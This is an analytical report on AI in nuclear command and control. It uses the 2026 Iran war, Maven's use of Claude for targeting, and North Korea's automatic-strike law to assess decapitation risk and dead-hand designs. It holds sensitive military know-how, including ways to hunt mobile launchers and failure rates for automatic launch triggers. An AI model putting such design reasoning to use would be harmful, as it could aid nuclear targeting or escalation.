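| Protecting NC3 networks from cyberattack | Some progress by June 2026 | Inside NC3 |
| Routing orders around compromised links | A general's proposal in 2025 | Inside NC3 |
| Preparing options for the president | Tools under development in 2024 | Advice to the decision-maker |
| Removing false missile tracks | Software under development in 2024 | Warning |
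| Combining data to spot missile threats | A plan reported in September 2026 | Warning |
| Choosing conventional targets | In use in Iran in 2026 | Outside NC3 |

So Shanahan's statement holds for the decision to launch, which every officer TWZ quotes on the subject reserves for a human, but it is too sweeping for the rest of NC3, where officials had openly said they wanted AI. The Initiative is right that AI is entering the surrounding work, but its title implies that AI is closer to the weapons than its examples show. None of this evidence places a frontier language model in the chain that detects an attack or carries a launch order. The evidence is also nearly all American, with very little on what Russia or Pakistan is doing.

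### How Israel found Khamenei

A small nuclear arsenal deters an attack only if some of the weapons and someone able to order their use would survive. AI could weaken confidence in their survival by helping a stronger opponent find leaders and missiles. The obvious recent case is the killing of Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, on 28 February 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran.

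Some accounts give AI most of the credit. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* refers to AI that "allowed frictionless decapitation in Iran" and predicts that the same technology is coming to the nuclear arsenal. The OECD's *AI-Driven Surveillance Enables Assassination of Iran's Supreme Leader* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, makes a similarly strong claim in its title. Software wrote the entry's summary. The entry bases the AI label on a news story about complex algorithms and data analysis, which it treats as "indicative of AI systems". That is weak evidence, since a program with no learned component can also use complex algorithms.

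The reporting behind these accounts describes a long intelligence operation that used AI for part of the work. *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (Berman, 2026) summarises a report in the *Financial Times*, whose sources said that Israel had broken into the cameras years earlier. One camera showed where Khamenei's bodyguards parked. From the footage, Israeli intelligence built up files on the guards' addresses, working hours and assignments. It used AI tools and other algorithms to sort this and much other data.

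*Hacked traffic cameras and US intelligence* (Shalev and Diamond, 2026) quotes an Israeli source who called Israel's targeting system an AI-powered "target production machine". The system took in satellite images, intercepted calls and reports from human agents, and produced a 14-digit map coordinate. A team of people checked its recommendations. Israel had built the system over the past decade, so much of it probably predates useful language models. In NPR's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026), Omer Benjakob, an Israeli cybersecurity reporter, says Israel very likely used advanced data fusion, which a layman "would call AI".

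The timing depended on more traditional spying. According to the *New York Times* report that Berman also summarises, the two governments had planned to attack on Friday night. The CIA then learned that Khamenei would be at his compound on Saturday morning while other senior leaders met there, and the governments postponed the attack. The *Financial Times* reported that the CIA also had a human source. In Pravda's *Mossad a CIA v akcii*, a Slovak summary of that report, more than six current and former Israeli intelligence officials call the killing a political decision and not only a technological success.

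These accounts show that Israel used some AI to process surveillance data, but not that it needed AI to find Khamenei, and none describes a language model helping to find him. Khamenei's own behaviour also mattered. Israel's defence minister said there had been no opportunity to strike him during the war of June 2025, when Khamenei probably sheltered underground and stopped communicating. In February he was above ground, in daylight, close to his senior commanders.

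### Maven and Claude

US forces did use a frontier model in the campaign. They used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, proposes targets and matches them with weapons. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. Commanders could use the system to list targets by type, rank them, and produce a new list after each round of damage reports.

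The sources disagree about how much of this Claude did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) says Claude is an add-on that helps operators use Maven's other parts and does not recommend targets directly. It adds that the parts that combine data and assess damage are older than any large language model. Defense One's version fits better with Maven's history, since the programme began in 2017 with software for sorting drone video, but outsiders can't check it. The details are not public, according to the Soufan Center (2026), a security research group.

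The increase in speed is easier to document. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the first day's total of more than 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But many targets in a first strike are buildings already in a database, and striking them faster doesn't show that the system can find a truck that moved last night.

### Finding launchers that move

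Truck-mounted missiles are the harder case, and perhaps the more important one for a small nuclear state. Shanahan considers it especially destabilising if AI lets a state reliably find and track mobile launchers or submarines, because these weapons are the most likely to survive a first strike. Their owner might fire early for fear of losing them, and the opponent might be tempted to attack first.

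A modest improvement in tracking matters much more to a small force than to a large one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state has 20 launchers and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one launcher survives is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. If better tracking raises the attacker's success rate to 98 per cent, that chance falls to 33 per cent. At the same higher success rate, a state with 200 launchers would still have a 98 per cent chance of keeping at least one.

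The outcomes may not be independent. If every crew refuels at the same kind of depot, an opponent who notices the habit could find all 20 launchers at once. Software that searches years of images for patterns is well suited to finding such habits. One camera exposed the routines of many bodyguards in a similar way.

AI can also shorten the delay between seeing a launcher and attacking it. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites an American general who said AI had cut the time to get intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. He was talking about warning crews of threats, but the same saving would matter when hunting launchers. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour moves about 33 metres in three seconds. After 25 minutes it could be anywhere within about 17 kilometres of where a drone saw it, an area of some 870 square kilometres.

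These advantages did not disarm Iran. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues at CNN reported that, after five weeks of strikes, American intelligence estimated that about half of Iran's launchers were intact, possibly including some buried under rubble. Ynetnews' *Iran regained operational access to about 70% of missile launchers*, which summarises another *New York Times* report, gives the estimate for mobile launchers by early May as about 70 per cent. The White House rejected that assessment. The higher figure may reflect launchers that Iran had dug out, or a different way of counting.

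Some of Iran's remaining missiles were probably not on anyone's target list. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor 2026) cites a report that the American commander told Washington in July that his list of targets was mostly exhausted. But *The Intelligence Assessment That Contradicts the "Destruction" Claims* (Ben Ari 2026), a Hebrew article for Ynet, cites a November *Wall Street Journal* report of an American estimate that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half of its prewar stock. Iran may have built some of these since the spring, but the target list, though long and quickly produced, was clearly incomplete.

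A nuclear state should take only limited comfort from this. Iran could lose half its launchers and keep fighting, but after similar losses a country with a dozen nuclear missiles might have too few left to get past missile defences. The Americans also sealed the entrances of many underground sites instead of destroying the sites, partly because they were short of bunker-busting bombs. An attacker willing to use nuclear weapons would not be limited by that shortage. But an attacker trying to prevent nuclear retaliation has to destroy nearly everything in the first hours, and the campaign in Iran did not come close to that in five weeks.

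### What Iran did about it

Iran's response is the best available evidence of what a weaker state does when a stronger one uses AI to target it. The Spokesman-Review's *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says* reports Western military assessments that Iran had spread its launchers across the country, kept moving them, and chosen replacements for senior commanders in advance. After the June 2025 war, its leaders had also planned to decentralise decisions by province, so that killing people in Tehran would not stop the fighting elsewhere.

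Iran also used decoys and deep bunkers. i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes* reports that the decoys may have drawn many of the attacks, and that crews could return launchers from the bunkers to use within hours of a strike. Decoys are a cheap way to counter image-recognition software as well as human analysts, since both depend on camera images.

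The Iranian record therefore shows dispersal, hiding and delegation to officers, but no automatic launch system, although Iran had good reason to expect attacks on its leaders and could presumably have wired a timer to a missile. This is only one case, and Iran's missiles carried conventional warheads. A provincial commander who fires a conventional missile without permission causes a serious incident, but firing a nuclear one may start a nuclear war. Leaders who let commanders decide when to fire conventional missiles may therefore refuse to give them the same authority over nuclear ones.

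Hiding and dispersal protect the missiles, while succession plans and pre-delegation help ensure that someone can still give the launch order. An automatic system also keeps a launch possible if the leaders are killed, but it can't protect the launchers, so a state whose missiles an opponent can find gains little from it. North Korea addressed the fear of decapitation in law in 2022, well before the strikes on Iran.

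Automation appeals most to a leader who expects to be killed while his missiles survive, and who distrusts the officers who would then control them. A leader who expects to lose the missiles has more reason to plan an early launch, which requires no new software. Singer writes in AI Frontiers that Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones overhead found them, in a cycle one military analysis called a "90-second war". A nuclear force under the same pressure would have an incentive to use its weapons before losing them.

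### Attacks on the command link

A missile that survives an attack is useless if the launch order never reaches it. An opponent could try to block the order, forge one, or read the messages to learn where the launchers are. Forgery is probably the hardest, because a launch order normally has to carry the right codes. Blocking an order is much easier, since it may be enough to disable a radio relay or the computer that directs messages to it.

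The Iran war began with an operation of this kind. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said that cyber and space operations had disrupted Iran's communications and sensors, leaving it unable to see or coordinate effectively. He does not mention AI in the remarks NPR quotes. According to Berman's summary of the *Financial Times*, Israel and the United States also disrupted mobile phone service around Khamenei's compound, so that anyone trying to warn his bodyguards would hear a busy signal. Armed forces could do both before they had frontier models.

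Frontier models might add skilled labour to cyber operations. Finding a flaw in unfamiliar software, writing code to exploit it and moving from one computer to the next takes experts a long time, and few people can do it well. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites a September 2026 report by Anthropic with evidence that states and other groups have tried to use advanced AI in cyber operations. Evidence of attempts doesn't show that they succeeded, though, and military networks are much harder to reach than ordinary ones.

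A military network with no internet connection is not completely sealed, because people have to bring in updates, spare parts and maintenance laptops. An attacker can tamper with one of these before it arrives (a supply-chain attack).

AI-assisted attacks on ordinary networks are weak evidence that AI could enable an attack on an isolated nuclear network. An attacker would first need a way in, which might require a human agent or a tampered component. The equipment inside may be decades old and of a design that appears in no public documents, so a model would have little to learn from. The attacker could not rehearse on the real system, and a mistake could reveal the operation in the middle of a crisis. A frontier model could plausibly help with the software, but much less with gaining access. No public evidence shows that AI has helped anyone break into a nuclear command link.

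Defenders can use the same tools, as in the cybersecurity work that Scharre and Depp describe. Whether AI favours the attacker or the defender here is an open question. A weaker state has particular reason to worry because it has fewer specialists and its opponents have the best models. It also can't easily prove that its network is free of intruders, and a leader who only suspects an intruder may behave much like one who has found one. The New Republic gives leaders some grounds for suspicion. It describes an American doctrine called "left of launch", which means stopping missiles before they take off, through cyberattack, sabotage and air strikes. The article claims that this worked against North Korean missile tests under President Obama. But new missiles often fail for ordinary engineering reasons, so failed tests are poor evidence of sabotage.

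A state that doubts its communication links could add simpler ones, such as buried cables, couriers and prearranged radio signals. These are slow, but they offer few openings for a cyberattack. The state could also give officers advance authority to launch, so that a blocked order would not prevent retaliation. Dispersal becomes less attractive, because scattered launchers need more links than launchers in one place, and every radio message may help an opponent find them.

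Automation is a particularly awkward answer to cyberattack because it gives hackers another computer to attack. A dead hand also usually treats silence from the leadership as one sign that the leaders are dead, and an attack on communication links produces the same silence. A system that reacted to silence alone could launch because of a hacker or a power cut. Perimeter reduced this danger by also requiring signs of nuclear explosions, but the instruments that detect explosions need links of their own, and an intruder might falsify their readings.

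### When a state's own analysts rely on a model

AI can mislead a government even if an opponent does nothing, because the government's own analysts may depend on software that presents old or doubtful information clearly and quickly. The best evidence comes from a conventional strike by the United States, which has more analysts and better data than any weaker nuclear state.

On the first day of the Iran war, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school was on land that had once belonged to a military compound. According to The Decoder, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its classification.

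How far AI was to blame is still disputed. In March, officials told the *New York Times* that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises a later Bloomberg investigation, which found that the Pentagon knew overreliance on AI had contributed, along with outdated data, a rushed schedule and cuts to the teams that protect civilians. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* cautions that the reporting does not show AI choosing to attack the school by itself. According to O'Connor, the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November.

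A wrong entry in an old database could have caused the same strike in 1995. Maven probably increased the number of entries that officers had to approve in a day, which left them less time to doubt each one. Larry Lewis, a former American government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such casualties often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing procedures can speed up that kind of error. There is also no good evidence that greater accuracy made up for the speed. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, disputes the claim that Maven's AI made targeting more accurate or reduced harm.

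In nuclear intelligence, a written summary could introduce a more subtle error by making one source look like several. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that an attack is coming, and then receives an intercepted phone call that is five times as likely if an attack is coming as if it isn't. The leader should now put the chance at about 5 per cent. If three agencies each delivered independent evidence of that strength, the chance would rise to about 56 per cent. But if all three had asked a language model to summarise the same intercept, the leader would have three well-written reports but only one piece of evidence, and the chance should stay at about 5 per cent.

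Analysts could make this mistake before AI, and Shanahan concedes that some effects of AI may not differ much from older problems. Models could make it more common, because a summary can drop the source and the word "possibly" and still read well. There seems to be no public evidence on whether North Korean or Pakistani analysts use language models in this way. Such use would be hard to detect, since an analyst can start using a model informally, without a new weapons programme or a decision by the leadership.

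The remedies differ from those for an enemy's surveillance. A government can require every assessment to name its original sources and say whether a model helped to write it. This costs almost nothing compared with a new missile. Hidden and dispersed forces help indirectly, because a leader who doesn't fear losing them can wait for a second source. Delegation may make matters worse if local officers receive the same summaries but have fewer people around them to question what the summaries say.

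A dead hand like Perimeter would still depend on analysts' assessments, because somebody has to switch it on first, and that person would use those assessments to decide whether the crisis was serious enough. That limits its value to a leader who distrusts his analysts and might prefer a dead hand because its sensors respond to explosions rather than written reports.

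## What North Korea's "automatic" strike clause commits it to

The law that North Korea's parliament, the Supreme People's Assembly, adopted on 8 September 2022 reads like the specification of a dead hand. Under Article 3, if an attack by hostile forces puts the nuclear command and control system in danger, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". North Korea has since changed its constitution, but the new passage on nuclear command concerns Kim Jong Un's authority over the weapons and his power to delegate their use. In May 2026 news outlets in several countries reported that the country had just put the automatic strike rule into its constitution, apparently confusing the constitution with the 2022 law.

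### What the two documents contain

38 North, an American website about North Korea, quotes the main parts of Article 3 in *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly*. Article 3 gives Kim "monolithic command" of the nuclear forces. A "state nuclear forces command organization", whose members he appoints, helps him from decision to execution. The automatic strike follows an "operation plan decided in advance". APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, by the South Korean defence researcher Lee Sangkyu, adds that the targets include the place the attack came from and the enemy's command centre. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, the automatic strike clause was new in 2022.

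The Assembly adopted the revised constitution on 23 March 2026, and South Korea's Ministry of Unification gave the text to journalists in early May. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) sets the old and new articles side by side. The 2023 constitution gave the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, Kim, command of all the armed forces. The new Article 89 repeats this and adds that he commands the nuclear forces. Under the same article, he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation.

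| Subject | 2022 nuclear law, Article 3 | 2023 constitution, Article 103 | 2026 constitution, Article 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim's command of nuclear weapons | Explicit | Implied by his command of all forces | Explicit |
| Role of the command organisation | Assists Kim | None | May receive authority to use the weapons |
| Automatic strike | Yes, if an attack endangers the command system | No | No |

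Kim's command was therefore new only to the constitution. The real novelty is the power to delegate, which the Institute for the Study of War calls North Korea's first mention of delegation in nuclear command. But that power may be slightly older than March 2026. Cha Du-hyeon and Han Ki-bum (2026), of the Asan Institute in Seoul, note that the ministry compared the new text with the September 2023 version, and list two rounds of amendments in between, in October 2024 and January 2025. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) also says the text probably combines several rounds of amendments.

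Some accounts of Article 89 get the delegation wrong. The Institute for the Study of War writes in one passage that Kim "should" delegate, but its own translation has "may", as does the Korean text that Cha and Han quote. In an Asia Business Daily report, South Korea's National Intelligence Service appears to say that the constitution delegates nuclear authority *to* Kim, probably a mistranslation of "grants". Article 89 lets Kim keep control of the weapons until he chooses to delegate it, whereas a duty to delegate would require him to give others control.

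### How the clause moved into the constitution

The first reports were mostly accurate. Newsfirst's *North Korea Grants Kim Command Over Nuclear Forces* (2026) described a new clause on command and delegation. *North Korea's amended constitution redefines borders and rejects reunification* (Kim, Park and Reddy, 2026) also described the clause, but with Kim Jong Un delegating to an official instead of an organisation. On 7 May the National Intelligence Service briefed members of the South Korean parliament. Asia Business Daily's account, based on what two of the lawmakers said afterwards, covers Kim Jong Un's new powers and the constitution's milder language about the South, but does not mention an automatic strike.

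Two days later, however, The News International's *North Korea ‘will fire nuclear weapon’ if Kim is killed* (2026), an agency report, stated that North Korea had changed its constitution to require nuclear retaliation if a foreign adversary assassinated Kim. As evidence it quoted the "revised Article 3 of the nuclear policy law", but the sentence it quoted is the one in the 2022 law, in a slightly different translation. Sinkewicz (2026), in *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike*, credited the same claim to The Telegraph. Aris (2026), in *North Korea changes constitution to trigger nuclear strike*, added a "snatch operation" to the events that would set off the strike.

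The constitution's own Article 3 defines who is a citizen. In North Korea Leadership Watch's translation, *DPRK Constitution 2026*, the defence chapter commits the state to developing nuclear weapons to deter war but contains no rule about when to fire them.

Bulin's article *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* suggests how the mistake could have happened. Article 89 of the constitution names the command organisation without explaining it, so Bulin turns to the 2022 law and quotes its automatic clause. That passage distinguishes the two documents, but the headline and opening sentence put the strike in the constitution. A journalist working quickly from a report like this could easily miss the distinction.

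Later reports went further. ARY News' *North Korea amends law to launch Nukes if Leader attacked* (2026) said North Korea would fire if Kim were eliminated "for any reason", which would include natural causes, but the law requires a hostile attack. IBTimes UK's *North Korea Vows Immediate Nuclear Strike On Assassination Of Kim Jong Un* called the arrangement a constitutional "dead hand" mechanism. London Loves Business' *Intelligence agencies assess heightened nuclear risk after North Korea policy shift* (2026) called it a "dead man switch" and added that retaliation would need no further political authorisation. Neither underlying document describes a device, though a reader of these reports would naturally picture one.

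*North Korea's new constitution deepens split with Seoul* (Huh, 2026) does not repeat the error. Its list of four main changes includes Kim's exclusive authority over nuclear weapons but not an automatic strike.

Press coverage had made a similar mistake in 2022. An AFP report carried by SpaceWar applied "automatically" to any imminent foreign threat. The law does allow North Korea to strike first in some circumstances, but the word "automatically" appears in the clause on attacks against the command system. That October, We Are The Mighty published *North Korea will automatically launch its nuclear arsenal* (2022), a headline that would also have fit the coverage of May 2026.

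Several reports treated the clause as a reaction to the killing of Iran's leader, Khamenei, but North Korea had adopted it more than three years earlier. In the agency report that The News International carried, Andrei Lankov, a historian at a university in Seoul, called Iran "the wake-up call" but allowed that the policy might already have existed. Unless the delegation power came from an earlier round of amendments, it is more plausibly a reaction to the killing, because the Assembly met about three weeks afterwards.

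### What would have to be automatic

The three meanings of "automatic" set out earlier in connection with Perimeter require very different things of North Korea.

A machine that launched by itself would have to recognise that the command system was "in danger". This is harder for a machine to judge than Perimeter's condition, because the North Korean clause does not require a nuclear explosion. A conventional missile that hit a command bunker would satisfy it, and a cyberattack on the communication links might too. Danger can also come before any damage, as when enemy aircraft are on their way. An engineer could use a measurable trigger instead, such as the loss of all signals from headquarters for an hour, but the machine would then react to lost communications alone, whereas Perimeter also requires a nuclear explosion.

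In another arrangement, authority passes to other people when the leadership stops communicating. The command organisation is the obvious recipient, and Article 89 allows Kim to delegate authority to it. But since Kim has to do the delegating, he would have to sign a conditional order beforehand for authority to pass without his acting at the time.

"Automatically" may instead describe how Kim expects officers to behave. They would hold a plan and a list of targets, and would fire without waiting for permission once they learned that the command system was under attack. *North Korean Nuclear Command and Control* (Smith and Bernstein, 2022), a study for the US Defense Department by researchers at the Air Force Academy and the National Defense University, gives an example. Some of the specialists they interviewed thought that North Korea might send missile submarines to sea at the start of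 a crisis with orders to fire at set targets unless a "no-go" message arrived in time. Others thought this too risky for Pyongyang.

An order of this kind can start a war by accident even though it needs no computer. Suppose, using invented figures, that a submarine must receive one cancelling message a day and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing to arrive. Over a 30-day patrol, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26 per cent. If the captain may fire only after three missed messages in a row, and the failures are independent, the chance falls to about 1 in 36,000. In a real crisis the failures would not be independent, because an enemy who jams one day's message will probably jam the next.

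### Five models of command

Smith and Bernstein finished their study in August 2022, a few weeks before the law appeared. Over 18 months they interviewed more than 20 specialists and examined how other nuclear states pass on launch authority. They describe North Korea's difficulty as its complete dependence on Kim. If only he can order a launch, an enemy can disarm the country by killing him, but giving someone else that authority creates a possible rival.

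They describe four basic models and a hybrid. The evidence column in the table also takes in the 2022 law and the 2026 constitution.

| Model | How the order reaches the forces | Evidence for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Kim sends a prepared order when he fears that an attack will remove him | One-man rule; a US intelligence assessment that only Kim can release the weapons; the 2022 clause | He may die before he sends it |
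| Devolution | Authority passes down a political line of succession | None clear in 2022; Article 89 might allow it | An heir may become a rival, or may choose not to retaliate |
| Delegation | Kim decides to use nuclear weapons and officers settle the details | Little that is specific | Kim may decide too late, or too soon |
| Pre-delegation | Officers receive conditional authority in case they lose contact with Kim | The threat from stronger enemies; Article 89 might allow it | Kim appears to distrust his generals, and isolated officers may misjudge events |
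| Hybrid | Front-line units get authority over short-range weapons; Kim keeps the long-range ones | Official statements in 2022 about tactical weapons for front-line units | Rival factions could end up with separate arsenals |

The automatic model's name is misleading, because Kim himself sends an order prepared in advance, such as "launch everything available at the planned targets". Smith and Bernstein also call this model the "button on Kim's desk". Until Kim sends the order, North Korea would probably store warheads and missiles in different places, under different organisations, so that no general could use them alone. They treat a true dead hand as a separate possibility. Most of their interviewees doubted that it would be viable for North Korea, but they do not rule it out.

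38 North's 2022 article, a follow-up to the study, concludes that the new law largely adopts the automatic model. According to the article, the law has no provision for passing authority to a successor, and survivors are meant to carry out the plan rather than reconsider it. This reading is reasonable, but it leaves open how the prepared order would be sent. The clause matters most if Kim is dead or out of reach and can't send the order himself, and the law does not specify who or what would send it instead.

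Article 89 of the constitution may fill the gap. It allows Kim to delegate the authority to use nuclear weapons, which differs from the study's "delegation" model, in which he has already decided to use them. The arrangement looks like devolution if party officials run the command organisation, and like pre-delegation if generals do. Lee expected a mixture of the two, and there seems to be no public list of the organisation's members.

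The choice also limits what North Korea can do with its weapons. Smith and Bernstein argue that a single prepared order suits only an all-or-nothing strike. A limited nuclear war needs someone to choose the next target and eventually order a ceasefire. If Kim were dead and nobody had inherited his authority, units with launch orders might have no one who could tell them to stop.

Exercises also provide some evidence, but it concerns a chain that begins with an order from Kim. Cha and Han write that in 2023 North Korea introduced a system called the "nuclear trigger", which covers the whole process from Kim's instruction to the use of a weapon. In April 2024 state media reported that rocket-launcher units had used it for the first time in a simulated nuclear counterattack, with Kim supervising. According to 38 North's *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (2026), North Korean drills show skill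 in nuclear command and in authenticating orders. Despite the name, the published descriptions of the "nuclear trigger" fit a system for managing people and weapons at least as well as they fit a launch machine, and they leave open what happens if no order comes.

### The case for a machine

Lee argues most directly that the clause refers to an "automated nuclear strike system" similar to Perimeter, and thinks it may go too far to infer that the clause delegates any authority. He presumes the clause is meant to deter South Korea's "Massive Punishment and Retaliation" plan, which targets the North's leaders and main military sites. He also says the result will depend on North Korea's technology and expects the country to try to build such a system in the long term, so his claim is more about its aims than its current capabilities.

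The political argument for a machine is stronger than the textual one. Smith and Bernstein report that Kim has replaced his senior officers much more often than his father and grandfather did, which suggests that he does not trust them. A machine can't plot against him or hold back to save itself. The United States has said that any North Korean nuclear attack would mean the end of the regime, so a general who survived Kim would have a good reason not to fire, and might be offered safety in return for restraint. Kim and his enemies can both foresee this. If his enemies expect the surviving generals to hold back, killing him looks safer. A machine would remove that expectation if they believed it would launch.

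Lee's comparison treats Perimeter as launching automatically, but in the better-supported accounts, officers in a bunker take the last step. A North Korean copy of the system the Soviet Union probably built would therefore still need people Kim trusted. If North Korea does keep its warheads apart from its missiles, crews would also have to assemble the weapons before a machine could launch them. In a surprise attack, when Kim would most need the machine, it might have nothing to fire. North Korea's sensors and computing raise further doubts.

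Kim could also get much of the deterrent effect without building an automatic system, because the clause alone can make South Korean planners wonder whether one exists. Smith and Bernstein think North Korea is deliberately keeping its nuclear command ambiguous, at least for now. North Korea has not publicly demonstrated such a system, but this is weak evidence either way. The Soviet Union tested Perimeter and kept it secret, even though a dead hand can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it.

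### The case for people with orders

There is more reason now than in 2022 to read the clause as describing delegation. That year, in *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, a Reuters analysis carried by The Business Standard, the American nuclear analyst Ankit Panda suggested that the wording might mean a senior official would have authority to order strikes if Kim died. This was speculation, because the law had no such provision. Article 89 now has one. It allows the organisation that the 2022 law created to receive authority to use the weapons, when previously that organisation could only help Kim make and carry out a decision.

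38 North's *Quick Take* goes further and finds it highly probable that Article 89 only makes existing war plans public. It argues that devolved authority has most likely existed for years, "especially as it was written into" the 2022 law. It is doubtful that the law devolves authority. Its published wording provides for an automatic strike and a command organisation but does not connect them, and 38 North's own 2022 article found no sign that North Korea intended to delegate launch authority. The *Quick Take* may well be right about the war plans, but the 2022 law does not prove it.

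The Institute for the Study of War adds a practical reason for delegation. North Korea is spreading its nuclear weapons across more kinds of launcher, and crews hiding in remote areas may lose contact with headquarters. Crews that are cut off can't retaliate unless they already have authority or someone other than Kim can reach them. The institute also cautions that it is unclear whether Kim would delegate in practice.

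The word "may" is the main problem for this reading. If an attacker killed Kim before he had delegated anything, Article 89 would give the command organisation no authority. The 2022 clause would still apply, with its plan decided in advance. So the two provisions probably serve different purposes. Article 89 lets Kim hand over authority when he sees a crisis coming, and the 2022 clause sets out what the forces should do if he doesn't. Cha and Han also treat the two as complementary, and conclude that together they would start a nuclear war automatically if anyone attacked the leadership.

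On present evidence, "automatically" most likely refers to standing orders. They fit the phrase "operation plan decided in advance", explain why North Korea practises authenticating orders, and require no technology it lacks. They do not make a strike certain. Officers would have to survive, learn what had happened, get the weapons ready and carry out a dead leader's orders, knowing how the United States would respond. The law could not compel them, because any court that might punish them for disobeying would probably be gone. North Korea has publicly committed itself to a threat, and the threat's credibility depends on preparations that outsiders can't see.

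### What would tell the readings apart

An automatic launch system would need tests, and the clearest sign of one would be a missile that launched on a relayed signal with no crew at the site. Other signs would be shock or radiation sensors wired to transmitters at several command posts, and missiles kept armed in peacetime. Intelligence agencies could miss all of these, as the Americans at first missed the significance of the Soviet test of 1984.

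A plan to transfer authority would leave different traces. Kim's deputies would need a command post well away from him, their own communications, and enough training to manage the weapons. Lower-ranking officers would need to know whose orders to accept. For this reason, Smith and Bernstein think a line of succession could not stay completely secret for long. If state media named the members of the command organisation, outsiders could at least tell whether party officials or generals would take over.

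If the clause means standing orders, the units that would fire the weapons should rehearse assembling and launching them after losing contact with headquarters, and should receive warheads early in a crisis. Front-line units keeping assembled weapons in peacetime would be evidence for the hybrid model.

In the exercises that state media have shown so far, Kim is present and gives the orders, which is consistent with every reading of the clause. A drill that began with his absence would be the most informative, because it would show whether a device, a deputy or a local commander acted next. North Korean television is unlikely to broadcast a drill that simulates Kim's death, so foreign governments would probably have to learn of it from intercepted communications.

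## What weaker nuclear states could build

As Smith and Bernstein describe it, an all-or-nothing retaliation system must detect an event that warrants a nuclear response and send the forces a simple one-way order to fire. A computer from the 1980s can send the order, but detecting the event takes sensors, and the order is useless unless a weapon is ready to fire when it arrives. For a state with a few dozen warheads, good sensors and ready weapons are harder to get than the software that connects them.

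### Five designs

A lost-contact switch launches when headquarters stops sending a regular signal. An explosion trigger, like the Soviet Perimeter, responds to signs of nuclear detonations. A launch-on-warning system responds to radar or satellite reports of incoming missiles. A trained classifier is used instead of a fixed threshold to detect an attack from sensor data. A language-model adviser reads reports and recommends a response, and a person makes the decision.

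| | Lost-contact switch | Explosion trigger | Launch on warning | Trained classifier | Language-model adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A radio receiver and a clock | Shock, light, pressure and radiation instruments at several sites | Radars or satellites covering every likely approach | Radar, infrared or seismic instruments | None; it reads reports |
| Surviving communications | A link to each launcher | Links that still work after nuclear explosions | Very fast links, needed only until the warheads land | The same as the system it feeds | A line to the leader |
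| Data | Records of past outages | Measurements of ordinary shocks and flashes | Background noise and known missile tracks | Many labelled examples of attacks and harmless events | Current intelligence as text |
| Computing | A cheap chip | A 1980s computer | Fast signal processing | A few graphics processors | A server |
| Testing | Drills with the link cut | Simulated inputs and a relayed launch | Years of live operation | Years of live operation | Exercises with experienced officers |
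| Weapons | Ready for as long as the switch is on | Ready, and able to survive a nuclear attack | Ready to launch within a minute or two | The same as the system it feeds | No special readiness |
| Likeliest false trigger | Jamming, a power cut or a broken radio | An accidental nuclear explosion | Noise, aircraft or a space launch | A harmless event unlike its training data | A plausible assessment with nothing behind it |

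The lost-contact switch costs almost nothing to build, but its timer is hard to set. Suppose, with invented figures, that the link to headquarters fails ten times a year, outages last 20 minutes on average, and the chance of one lasting longer than t minutes is e^(−t/20). A one-hour timer would then go off by mistake about once every two years, and a three-hour timer about once in 800 years. But the three-hour timer would give an enemy who has just killed the leadership three hours to hunt for the launchers. The 800-year estimate applies only in peacetime, because in a war the enemy might jam the link all day.

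An explosion trigger avoids that fault, but it suited the Soviet Union better than it would suit North Korea. Soviet planners expected a nuclear first strike, whereas South Korea has no nuclear weapons, and its plan for killing the North's leaders relies on conventional missiles and special forces. A trigger that detects only nuclear explosions would miss such an attack. Engineers could make it respond to heavy shocks near command bunkers instead, but then an earthquake or ordinary bombing might set it off. Pakistan would have particular reason to worry about this, because the Kashmir earthquake of October 2005 shook the north of the country violently and also cut telephone lines.

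Anyone with a few graphics processors can train a classifier, but showing that it is safe takes much longer. If a system runs for n years without a false alarm, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n a year. To show that it gives fewer than one false alarm a decade, they would need 30 years of operation without any. They could run ten copies at ten sites and finish in three years, but only if the copies made independent errors, and copies of the same software mostly don't. The same arithmetic applies to a fixed rule, though engineers can also check a rule by reading it.

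Data on explosions are less scarce than data on missile attacks. The nuclear powers have carried out about 2,000 test explosions, most of them underground, and seismologists have recorded many earthquakes to compare them with. A classifier trained on these records could make an explosion trigger more accurate. The records are an imperfect match for an attack, since a bomb that explodes in the air over a city shakes the ground much less than a buried one.

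### How little warning there is to gain

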